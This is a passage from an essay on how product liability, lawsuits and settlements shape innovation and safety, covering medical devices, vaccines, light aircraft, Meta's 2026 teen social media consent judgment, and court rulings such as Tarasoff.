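This evidence is only a correlation between companies. A company that makes complicated and dangerous machines may need more research and more insurance than a furniture maker, even if neither cost affects the other. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo avoids part of this problem by using changes in state law. After some states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice lawsuits, inventors there patented fewer medical devices than inventors in other states. The likely reason is that doctors who had less fear of lawsuits wanted less equipment that prevents injuries, which left inventors with a smaller market.

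Publicity can have a similar effect to liability. In late 2009, American news media reported that CT scanners had exposed patients to far too much radiation. In a 2021 study, Galasso and Luo compared radiation devices with other medical devices before and after the reports. Innovation increased across the radiation device industry, particularly in features that reduce the danger from radiation. Manufacturers knew how to work on the problem, and worried hospitals were willing to buy the improvements.

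The scanner study helps explain why the effect of lawsuits is hard to isolate. A serious accident can produce bad publicity, new demand for safety and a wave of claims at the same time.

### What companies do while they are in court

The expectation of lawsuits may encourage research, but the lawsuits themselves can delay its results. A 2026 study by Galasso and Luo examined what happened after patients sued over medical devices. The 2024 version covers 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020 and uses multidistrict litigation, which brings similar federal lawsuits from around the country before one judge. According to their summary, the sample included 37 of these groups of lawsuits, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

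The study measured new products by counting applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. While a company was fighting lawsuits over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that kind. A company with a 10 percent chance of applying in a normal year would have about a 6 percent chance during the litigation. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Applications from competitors selling the same kind of device also fell, though by less.

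The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not fall. This suggests that companies continued to invent but waited to bring new devices to market.

One reason companies wait to redesign a product is the fear that a plaintiff will use the new design as evidence against the old one, as François Castaing described at Chrysler. Galasso and Luo cite lawyers who advise clients to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation. A lawsuit can therefore give a company a reason to develop a safer product but also delay it.

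Other factors, such as problems with a company's technology, could both lead to lawsuits and reduce the number of devices it launches. To rule this out, Galasso and Luo looked for changes in litigation with outside causes. The FDA usually publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, but from 1999 to 2019 it put many reports on about 100 kinds of device into a database the public could not see. Whether reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Using this difference, Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduced the number of new products.

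Their other test used the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which held that federal law generally bars state-law suits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Litigation over those devices then declined, and the slowdown in new products that had accompanied it eased. This single ruling measurably affected which products companies launched because it removed a whole class of claims at once.

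Devices that came to market during or after litigation had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and sued companies filed more safety patents. Patients waited longer for new devices but got safer ones. Galasso and Luo do not calculate whether the added safety was worth the delay.

### Jaw implants and the companies that made their plastic

Liability harmed innovation much more when it reached material suppliers. In the 1970s and 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont and Dow Chemical supplied many of the plastics and silicones used in medical implants, and warned implant makers that they took no responsibility for testing the finished devices.

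Vitek, the leading maker of jaw joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. It could not pay the full damages it owed, so many patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had plenty of money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits after a maker of breast implants went bankrupt. Suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products such as heart valves that had nothing to do with these cases.

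Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that had not caused the lawsuits. Their 2019 draft covers all granted American medical device patents with application dates between 1985 and 1995. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent after 1990 relative to patenting of other devices. For example, if patents on other devices had grown from 100 to 150 a year, implant patents would have fallen from 100 to 96.

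Patenting by American implant manufacturers fell even in comparison with foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. This points to the shortage of materials as the main cause, since any fear of implants among patients would have hurt American and foreign manufacturers alike. The chemical companies' own research did not suffer. Even DuPont patented as many new polymers as before, because implants were a small part of its market.

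In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that supply materials for implants but do not design or make them. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost the country at least $4.1 billion a year, not subtracting any benefit from avoiding implants that might have failed.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

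Some manufacturers of childhood vaccines had left the market in the 1980s for a similar reason. Parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage, a link that later research did not support. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the vaccine's manufacturers faced nine product liability lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

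Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The Act created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove the manufacturer was at fault. People must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz* the Court held that the Act also rules out any claim that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

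Research on vaccines continued under this protection. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that clinical trials of new vaccines increased 2.5-fold for diseases affected by three policies, including the 1986 Act, that made vaccines more profitable. The estimate does not isolate the Act's effect. A whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects reached American toddlers in 1991 and infants in 1996. Japan had used a vaccine of this type since 1981. The lawsuits may have increased American interest in it, but it had not reached American children when Congress acted.

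Light aircraft manufacturers faced a different problem, because their products can stay in service for decades. Sontag (1994), in *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation*, described the industry from the perspective of a company that made aircraft ignition systems. American production had fallen by more than 90 percent since 1979. By 1987 Piper was paying $30 million a year for liability insurance on sales of $75 million, and it still had to cover the first $25 million of claims. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

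Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, but in 1993 it was still spending $20 million a year on product liability and defending about 200 lawsuits over planes it had already sold. Suppliers also left the market, and Beech Aircraft reported that it had to replace more than 100 of them.

To avoid being the manufacturer, some companies sold plans and parts for planes that customers assembled at home, which made the customer legally responsible for most manufacturing defects. In 1993 companies sold more than 2,000 of these kits, over twice the number of finished planes. Sontag asked whether readers would rather fly in a plane from Cessna or one from someone's garage. The shift to kits was a perverse result if liability was supposed to improve safety.

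Sontag's company was a frequent defendant, so he had an interest in blaming the courts. Higher fuel prices, high interest rates and competition from well-made used planes also hurt sales in the 1980s. But Cessna's and Piper's liability costs were large enough to matter even in a healthy market.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the manufacturers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna, which had promised to resume production if Congress acted, did so in 1996 at a new factory in Kansas. American manufacturers' deliveries of light aircraft rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1994 to about 2,800 in 2000, still far below the nearly 18,000 delivered in 1978. The strong economy of the late 1990s must have contributed to the recovery.

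Planes do not seem to have become more dangerous when their manufacturers stopped being liable. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane became less likely to have an accident after it turned 18. They suggest that owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

### Why some companies redesign and others leave

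Judge Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, but a company can also stop selling the product. Redesigning the product saves the company money if the change costs less than the liability it would avoid. Even then, the company has a financial reason to keep selling it only if its profit is larger than the liability that remains.

Suppose an implant maker earns $50 million a year before legal costs and expects to pay $20 million in damages. A redesign that costs $5 million a year would cut the damages in half. The company would earn $30 million without the redesign and $35 million with it, so liability leads to a safer implant. Now suppose the company's plastic supplier earns $500,000 a year from implants and expects to pay $5 million in damages. The supplier does not design the implant and cannot make it safer, so it stops selling the plastic, and the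 implant maker may have to close.

A supplier's liability risk grows when its customers cannot pay damages, because injured people then have a stronger reason to sue the supplier. The risk also grows when nobody can predict the damages. Galasso and Luo expect large suppliers to withdraw where harms are hard to predict and many customers are small companies that could go bankrupt. They think these conditions may arise in artificial intelligence and robotics.

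The effect of liability also depends on the product's age. Claims over planes that Cessna sold in 1970 cost the company money but give it no further reason to improve, because a new wing design can't reduce them. The prospect of such claims could have influenced its engineers in 1970, but only weakly, since at an interest rate of 8 percent, $1 million in damages due in 20 years is worth about $215,000 today. Congress protected manufacturers only from claims over older planes, which removed a large current expense while keeping most of the incentive to design new planes safely.

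The implant statute was just as selective, protecting companies that only supplied materials and leaving the designers of implants liable. The vaccine statute went further and removed design claims against the companies that could have changed the design. The argument for this is that vaccines slow the spread of disease, which also protects people who do not take them. A manufacturer earns nothing from that benefit, so it may abandon a vaccine that is worth far more to the public than the harm it causes.

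The same reasoning does not apply to every product that disappears after a wave of lawsuits. If a device injures people so often that its manufacturer could not compensate them and still make a profit, the manufacturer should stop selling it. But counts of patents and new products would record that decision as a loss of innovation.

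## What can a settlement require that a verdict cannot?

The makers of implants, vaccines and light aircraft decided for themselves how to respond to lawsuits. A verdict usually awards money and leaves that decision to the company, but a settlement can require specific design changes. If the company agrees to them in a consent judgment, the court can punish it for failing to make them.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted a judgment of this kind on August 26, 2026. The judgment sets the hours when American teenagers can use the apps and when the apps can make their phones buzz. But it binds only Meta, and its plan for bringing in the rest of the industry was far from complete by mid-November. By then, TikTok had followed with a weaker deal in a single state.

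### Why an agreement can go further than an order

An injunction issued after a trial can also require a company to change its conduct, but it must address the violation the plaintiff proved, and the First Amendment limits how far it can restrict speech. The parties can agree to more in a settlement. In *Local Number 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve a consent judgment that gives the plaintiff more than the court could have ordered after a trial.

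The judge still has to review the deal. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), from the state attorneys general and Meta, cites the usual test, under which the agreement must be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and must not violate the law or public policy. Lawyers and technical experts for both sides had negotiated for more than two years, so they could work out details that a jury never would, such as when the school day ends.

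Outsiders had almost no time to object. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment the same day the parties filed their motion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

### The trials before the agreement

The states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta denied the allegations.

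The main legal obstacle was Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs in this and thousands of similar cases targeted features the companies built themselves. For example, a user makes a video of a dangerous stunt, but the platform decides to play the next video automatically. In 2024 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the claim that it had failed to warn of known addiction risks, according to Gazetteer SF's *Meta's $17 billion settlement doesn't resolve the issue of social media addiction*.

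A Los Angeles jury first tested the design theory in a bellwether trial, a single case that helps both sides judge what many similar ones are worth. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. The trial court upheld the verdict in June, ruling that it rested on the apps' design features, not on what other people had posted. Neither company had to change any feature as a result.

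New Mexico sued Meta separately, and a jury there imposed $375 million in penalties in March. In August a judge ordered the company to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people. EPIC, a privacy group, puts the whole judgment at nearly $1 billion.

Companies also settled to avoid trials. By May 21, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had settled the first federal case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies.

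The states' own trial against Meta opened in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Their case relied heavily on Meta's internal research, obtained in discovery. Meta settled the following week without admitting wrongdoing. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media attributes the settlement to the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. The verdicts elsewhere may have raised the price of settling, but they did not start the negotiations, which were under way by the summer of 2024.

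### How much Meta pays

News reports put the settlement at anywhere from $17 billion to $18 billion, mostly because they add up different agreements:

| Payment | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed, over ten years | $12 billion | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| Conditional on rivals accepting similar terms | About $5 billion | The same |
| Separate settlement with Texas | About $1 billion | Texas |

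The first two rows total about $17.1 billion, or $17.2 billion by PPC Land's reading of the exhibits. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reaches roughly $18 billion by including Texas. Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) reports that most of the states also received part of another $459 million for unrelated privacy claims.

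The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Meta could treat them as a cost of doing business, so the judgment's effect on Meta's products depends mainly on the other terms.

### What Meta has to build

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's terms. Users under 18 will have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must silence notifications to teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. between August 15 and June 15. It must stop showing them how many likes a post has and remove image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

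Teenagers will also be able to switch to a feed that an algorithm has not personalized for them, but the personalized feed will remain the default.

Many of these rules are useless if a 14-year-old can claim to be 21. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, using methods that meet set accuracy thresholds. Suppose an app has 10 million teenage users and 90 million adult users, and its software classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It would miss 1 million teenagers and wrongly restrict 9 million adults, who would then have to prove their age.

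An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to Fortune (2026). Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and can take concerns directly to the committee. The auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, but Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds.

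The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, and Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute objects that parents will not be able to judge the platform for themselves. In this respect the settlement is worse than a trial, because discovery brought Meta's earlier research into open court, while the auditor's findings may never become public.

Meta has six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes. Nobody can yet measure their effect on teenagers.

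### Why Meta wants its rivals bound

A limit on one app may send teenagers to another. If a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and two on TikTok, a two-hour limit on Instagram alone could shift the extra hour to TikTok, along with the advertising revenue. If TikTok has the same limit, the hour can't move there. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes this argument for a common standard. The failed federal rule on table saws had the same appeal, since it would have covered every competitor.

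The judgment is meant to get the same result with money. It names Snap, TikTok and YouTube as "Core Industry Members." According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*, each can satisfy the condition by signing a binding settlement with the same states, by becoming subject to equivalent federal or state laws, or by voluntarily adopting equivalent rules and certifying that it follows them. The three companies must also take on comparable payments, which the legal scholar Clay Calvert puts at about $5.3 billion.

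Once all three are bound, Meta owes the states the extra $5 billion or so. Its daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and the nightly block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The states therefore have a large financial incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller calls the payment a bounty and has found no precedent for it. Joseph McNally, a lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation*, thinks Meta designed the clause so that making its apps safer would not put it at a business disadvantage.

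Other clauses protect Meta if the market changes. A state that gives a competitor better terms for comparable claims must give Meta the same terms. A new app can also undo the condition if it resembles the existing ones and has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

Meta does fairly well however its rivals respond. If they all accept, it pays more but competes on equal terms. If even one refuses, Meta keeps the $5 billion and the looser limits. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) adds that the deal could push competitors into the same rules while leaving Meta's core business of recommending content largely intact.

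YouTube and TikTok have more to lose from a time limit than Instagram does. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of 1.9 hours a day on YouTube and 1.5 on TikTok, but only 0.9 on Instagram. A two-hour limit would not affect the average Instagram user in that survey, though it would affect heavy users. A one-hour limit would cut average YouTube use from 1.9 hours a day to at most one.

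### What the rivals have done since

About a month after Meta's settlement, TikTok settled with Alabama. It will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with it. As in Meta's settlement, the state can earn more by persuading others, but here the others would be agreeing to TikTok's terms.

Keller finds those terms weaker than Meta's, although some of the language is identical. Whether they count as equivalent helps decide whether Meta owes the states $5 billion. Alabama also signed Meta's settlement, so Meta might argue that it deserves the weaker terms there too, and the clause meant to raise industry standards could then lower them.

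Snap settled with two individual plaintiffs on November 2, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles bellwether trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube's parent company had already resolved the claims against them, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. These deals do not satisfy the condition in Meta's judgment, which counts only settlements with the states that impose equivalent duties.

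The states are also divided over the Meta deal. New Mexico stayed out, and Fortune reports that its attorney general considers the deal weaker than what his state has won. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts."

### Will the new limits work?

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement leaves in place infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that a user never reaches the end of the feed. The time limit stops the scrolling after two hours, but it doesn't make the app easier to put down before then.

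Other critics say the agreement relies too much on parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an organization that sues technology companies, wants Meta to change the default algorithms that keep children on its platforms. Low use of Meta's earlier safety tools supports this complaint. According to internal data cited by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, fewer than 2 percent of users adopted some of them, and parents supervised fewer than 1 percent of Meta's young American users through the app.

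But these figures are a better argument against optional tools than against the new time limits. Earlier tools did little because families had to turn them on. The daily limit and the night block are on by default, so they will stay in force if parents remain as inactive as before. For the same reason, few teenagers will probably choose the non-personalized feed. Default limits also make age checks more important, since teenagers may find it easier to pretend to be adults than to persuade a parent to lift them.

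The evidence is probably strongest for the night block. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) says studies have found that the apps disrupt sleep. The researcher also thought the response was slow. Facebook introduced the like button in 2009, and the researcher published a paper on its possible harm to adolescents in 2013, 13 years before the settlement.

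Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta and testified at the Oakland trial, wants the company to be required to achieve results, with independent researchers measuring the harm that young people experience. If a judgment only specified features, Meta could install all of them and still leave teenagers no better off. Such a judgment can be easier to enforce, though, because anyone can check whether an app closes at midnight.

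Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, replies to such critics that every settlement is a compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one. If the states had continued, a jury might have rejected their claims, or an appeals court might have accepted Meta's Section 230 defense after years of delay.

By settling, the states also gave up the chance of an appeals ruling in their favor. Gazetteer SF notes that Meta and other companies can still raise Section 230 as a defense in the thousands of remaining cases. State suits against OpenAI already make claims similar to those against Meta, and the judges in those suits will have no appellate decision from this case to follow.

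### A rule that legislators could not pass

Citing the First Amendment, several courts have blocked state laws on young people's use of social media. Keller argues that settlements let governments get around this problem, since a company can agree to restrictions that a legislature could not impose. Another critic, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the Meta deal "jawboning," or pressing a middleman to limit speech that the government cannot limit directly.

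Meta can give up its own rights to end a lawsuit. But teenagers also have First Amendment rights, and neither they nor the adults who may have to prove their age signed the agreement. Keller objects that they had no real opportunity to challenge it.

Supporters can answer that the main terms concern hours and features and do not single out any opinion. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, thinks that by asking a judge to approve the terms, Meta effectively conceded that law enforcement can regulate a platform's design. Her argument is more political than legal, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and a future defendant can still dispute the point.

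The objection is stronger if the industry-wide clause succeeds. Meta chose its restrictions after a long negotiation, but its rivals would face attorneys general who stand to collect about $5 billion from Meta for imposing restrictions on those rivals.

### Smith & Wesson's isolated promise

In March 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson also agreed to change its products and asked other gunmakers to follow. About 30 cities and counties had sued gun manufacturers over the costs of gun violence, and the Clinton administration was threatening to sue on behalf of public housing authorities. In exchange for protection from many of these claims, Smith & Wesson promised to build locks into its guns within two years and to make the guns hard for young children to fire. It also promised to spend 2 percent of its gun revenue on "smart guns," which only an authorized person can shoot.

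This agreement had an industry clause as well. Smith & Wesson had to put smart-gun technology in its new designs within three years, but it had to put the technology in every new gun only if the eight largest manufacturers agreed to do the same.

None of Smith & Wesson's major competitors signed the agreement. The National Rifle Association denounced the company for surrendering, and many gun owners stopped buying from it. The company laid off workers in the autumn of 2000. In May 2001 its British owner, which had paid $112 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million plus the assumption of its debts. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement.

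Smith & Wesson's customers objected to the deal itself and could punish the company by buying an equally good gun from a competitor. Meta is unlikely to have this problem because, although teenagers may dislike Instagram's new limits, they are less likely to boycott it on principle, and their friends already use it.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes others commit with their products. It also required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind. The Act still allows some claims, including certain design-defect claims, but it removed most of the pressure that had led Smith & Wesson to negotiate.

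The boycott was only one of the causes of the Act. States had begun passing similar laws in response to the cities' lawsuits before Smith & Wesson signed the agreement. The 2005 Act also extended one of the agreement's aims to the whole industry by requiring licensed dealers to supply a lock or secure storage device with nearly every handgun they sell to the public. Smith & Wesson's new owner, a company that made gun locks, also built locks into its revolvers.

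### Target's website

The National Federation of the Blind won a settlement from the retailer Target over its website. Blind people use software that reads web pages aloud, but the software can't describe a picture unless the page's code includes a text label. In 2006 the Federation and a blind student sued Target because its website lacked many of these labels and customers could not complete a purchase without a mouse. A federal judge in California let part of the case continue, ruling that disability law could cover a website closely connected to physical stores.

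The parties settled in August 2008, and Target agreed to pay $6 million to blind Californians who had tried to use the site and to make it accessible by the end of February 2009 under written technical guidelines. The Federation would test the site for three years, and Target would pay for the testing and train its web developers. Damages alone would have compensated the customers without requiring Target to label the images on its site.

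Like Meta's judgment, the settlement combined a detailed specification with outside checks. The organization that did the testing had brought the lawsuit and had members who used the site, so it had more reason to be strict than a hired auditor would.

The settlement required nothing of other retailers, and most websites remained difficult for blind people to use. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, ran automated tests on the home pages of a million popular websites in 2019 and found failures on 97.8 percent of them. In 2025 the figure was 94.8 percent. A single faint line of text is enough to fail a page, so a page can improve and still fail. Even so, these figures make it unlikely that Target's competitors adopted its guidelines after seeing what the lawsuit cost.

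## Why did some rulings bind practice and others not?

Target labeled the images on its website after a lawsuit, but most other websites stayed hard for blind people to use. In the late 1970s, by contrast, American psychotherapists became more willing to warn people their patients had threatened, even in states where the leading court ruling on the subject was not binding.

Rulings seem to have changed practice most when firms could tell what to do, could do it cheaply, and did not lose business to competitors who ignored the ruling. Firms are also most likely to change without a court under these conditions, so it is easy to give a ruling too much credit.

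### Eye tests and death threats

Researchers who studied doctors and therapists could ask them about court rulings, but it is hard to tell from a car or a song what its makers thought of one.

Barbara Helling had complained to her eye doctors for years about irritation, which they blamed on her contact lenses. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until she was 32. By then she had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and had lost most of her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides testified that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had glaucoma. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found the doctors negligent anyway. It quoted Judge Hand's opinion on tugboat radios and reasoned that the test was simple and inexpensive.

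The legal scholar Jerry Wiley later surveyed ophthalmologists in 17 states. According to *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (Schwartz, 1994), Washington rose from thirteenth in 1973 to fifth in 1977 for routine testing of patients under 40. Its largest increase came in the year after the ruling, and 27 percent of the ophthalmologists reported testing more. But Wiley credited the ruling with only a small part of the increase, because testing had also risen in other states.

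Daniel Givelber, another legal scholar, thought this might be too cautious, because doctors elsewhere could reasonably have feared that their own courts would copy Washington's. Suppose testing rose by 20 percentage points in Washington and 15 in other states. Comparing the two gives an effect of 5 points. But if 10 of the 15 points elsewhere came from fear of a similar ruling, the true effect in Washington could be as large as 15.

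Optometrists, who examine eyes but are not physicians, also changed their practice. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983) found more pressure tests on patients under 40 at a college in Pennsylvania and a clinic in Maryland. The Washington ruling bound neither, so this result is consistent with either Givelber's explanation or a general trend.

Some doctors did not need to change. After the ruling, Schwartz asked his own ophthalmologist in Los Angeles whether his last eye exam, done before he turned 40, had included the test, and the doctor said "Of course."

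The evidence of an effect is stronger for *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they did, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

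Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that the therapists had a duty to warn her. After rehearing the case, it replaced that duty in 1976 with a broader one, to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim." Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might do this by warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight metropolitan areas. Californians were more likely than therapists elsewhere to have heard of the case and to have issued warnings. Therapists everywhere were more willing to protect potential victims in 1980 than in 1975, but willingness to warn grew most in California, as one would expect if the ruling mattered. The comparison may understate the ruling's effect, because the court had first announced a duty to warn before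 1975.

Many therapists, however, mistakenly believed that they had to warn the victim, which was the duty in the 1974 opinion that the court had withdrawn. *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Givelber's conclusion that the withdrawn opinion affected therapists far more than the one that replaced it. The questionnaire for the paper's 1987 survey of 872 therapists described the duty as a duty to warn, because that was how the profession understood it.

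The law then moved toward the mistaken reading. Under a California statute that took effect in 1986, therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police about a serious threat. Other states soon adopted rules too, and according to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, a "duty to warn" was law across much of the country within about a decade. The cautious reading had helped to bring about this change, as also happened with copyright licenses.

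"Warn the victim" probably spread partly because it is much easier to remember and carry out than "use reasonable care." Critics worried that therapists would issue needless warnings or turn away the patients who most needed treatment. Three quarters of the therapists in Givelber's survey said they could judge a patient's dangerousness with probable or certain accuracy, but most research at the time had found such predictions poor.

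A ruling can also fail because few people hear of it. In 1980 the Supreme Court of Canada expanded doctors' duty to tell patients about the risks of treatment. Two years later, the legal scholar Gerald Robertson found that only 26 percent of Canadian surgeons had heard of the decision. Almost 60 percent of that group had changed their practice, or about 15 percent of all surgeons.

### What manufacturers learned from being sued

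Eye doctors and therapists received fairly specific instructions. Schwartz points out that such instructions are unusual, and that doctors ordinarily know only that an expert witness might someday criticize their work. Manufacturers are in much the same position.

For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at nine large manufacturers. They concluded that liability strongly influenced design and was the most fundamental outside pressure on it, but they called the signal from the courts "extremely vague."

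Schwartz checked the study's conclusion against the interviews and found that it fit poorly. The text showed that regulation and reputation also mattered, and that liability had significantly improved the safety of designs at only one of the nine companies. The study is better evidence that safety officials worried about lawsuits than that lawsuits changed many products.

Larger surveys in the late 1980s found more change. The consulting firm Egon Zehnder telephoned 101 senior executives, and more than half said that the threat of liability had led their companies to add safety features. The Conference Board, a business research group, asked risk managers at 232 large corporations what they had done because of product liability. About 37 percent of the companies had improved their labels, 32 percent had made a design safer, and 22 percent had changed how they manufactured or operated. Companies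 may have changed labels most often because printing a new warning costs much less than changing a design.

A second Conference Board survey went to 2,000 chief executives, and only about 270 replied. Of these, 35 percent had made products safer because of actual liability, but 36 percent had dropped product lines. Executives with a grievance against the courts may have been more likely to reply. The risk managers in the earlier survey, by contrast, had an incentive to report improvements, which could make their own work look effective.

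The vagueness comes partly from the legal test for a design defect. Kenneth Ross, a lawyer who advises manufacturers, argues in *Product Liability Law and Its Effect on Product Safety* (In Compliance Magazine) that companies cannot predict how a jury will apply the test. Selling a safety device as an optional extra is also risky, because it shows that a safer design exists. Ross advises companies to consider selling the safest version of a product everywhere.

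A vague threat can still affect decisions inside a company. The risk manager of a supermarket chain told Schwartz that executives often rejected safety proposals whose only benefit was customers' goodwill. They usually approved a proposal if the manager could show that it would have prevented a recent successful claim. A city risk manager in Los Angeles said much the same about elected officials. In these organizations, a lawsuit helped people who already wanted a safety measure get it funded.

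Schwartz used such evidence to separate a strong claim about tort law from a moderate one. He rejected the strong claim, that tort law makes people take precautions as thoroughly as economists' models predict, because negligence remained common among drivers, doctors and manufacturers. He thought the evidence generally supported the moderate claim, that tort law prevents a meaningful amount of harm, though much less than the models predict. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) gave a less favorable assessment, calling product liability "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism."

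### When advisers exaggerate a ruling

Few managers read court opinions. They learn about them from lawyers, consultants and trade journals, whose accounts can be wrong.

Most American employees work "at will," which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Around 1980, courts in some states began to let dismissed employees sue if, for example, a company handbook had implied that they would keep their jobs as long as they worked well. *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), by Lauren Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger, compared the courts' record with what journals for lawyers and personnel managers wrote about these suits, and concluded that the journals had greatly exaggerated the threat.

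Lawyers and personnel managers both stood to gain from the exaggeration, since a worried employer needs a lawyer to review its handbook and a personnel department to supervise dismissals. But the writers may have exaggerated without being dishonest, because journals are more likely to report a huge verdict than a hundred failed claims, and advisers get less blame for overstating a risk than for missing one.

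Exaggeration can give a ruling more influence than its legal force justifies, but not always in the direction the court intended. An employer that fears being sued over dismissals can treat its staff more fairly, or it can delete reassurances about job security from its handbook and add a disclaimer that it may dismiss anyone at any time. The disclaimer removes the legal risk without giving employees any more security.

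### How an insurer helped make anesthesia safer

Insurers can turn a vague threat of liability into specific instructions, because they see many claims and pay for most of them. In the early 1980s, anesthesia accounted for a small share of malpractice claims, but those claims were very expensive because a patient who stops getting oxygen during an operation can suffer brain damage within minutes.

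The insurer that covered the anesthesia departments of Harvard's nine teaching hospitals raised concerns about these losses, and doctors in those departments wrote minimum standards. For example, an anesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation and check the patient's blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The standards took effect in mid-1985. Schwartz reports that anesthesiologists put up little resistance, partly because they expected fewer claims and lower premiums. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national guidelines in October 1986.

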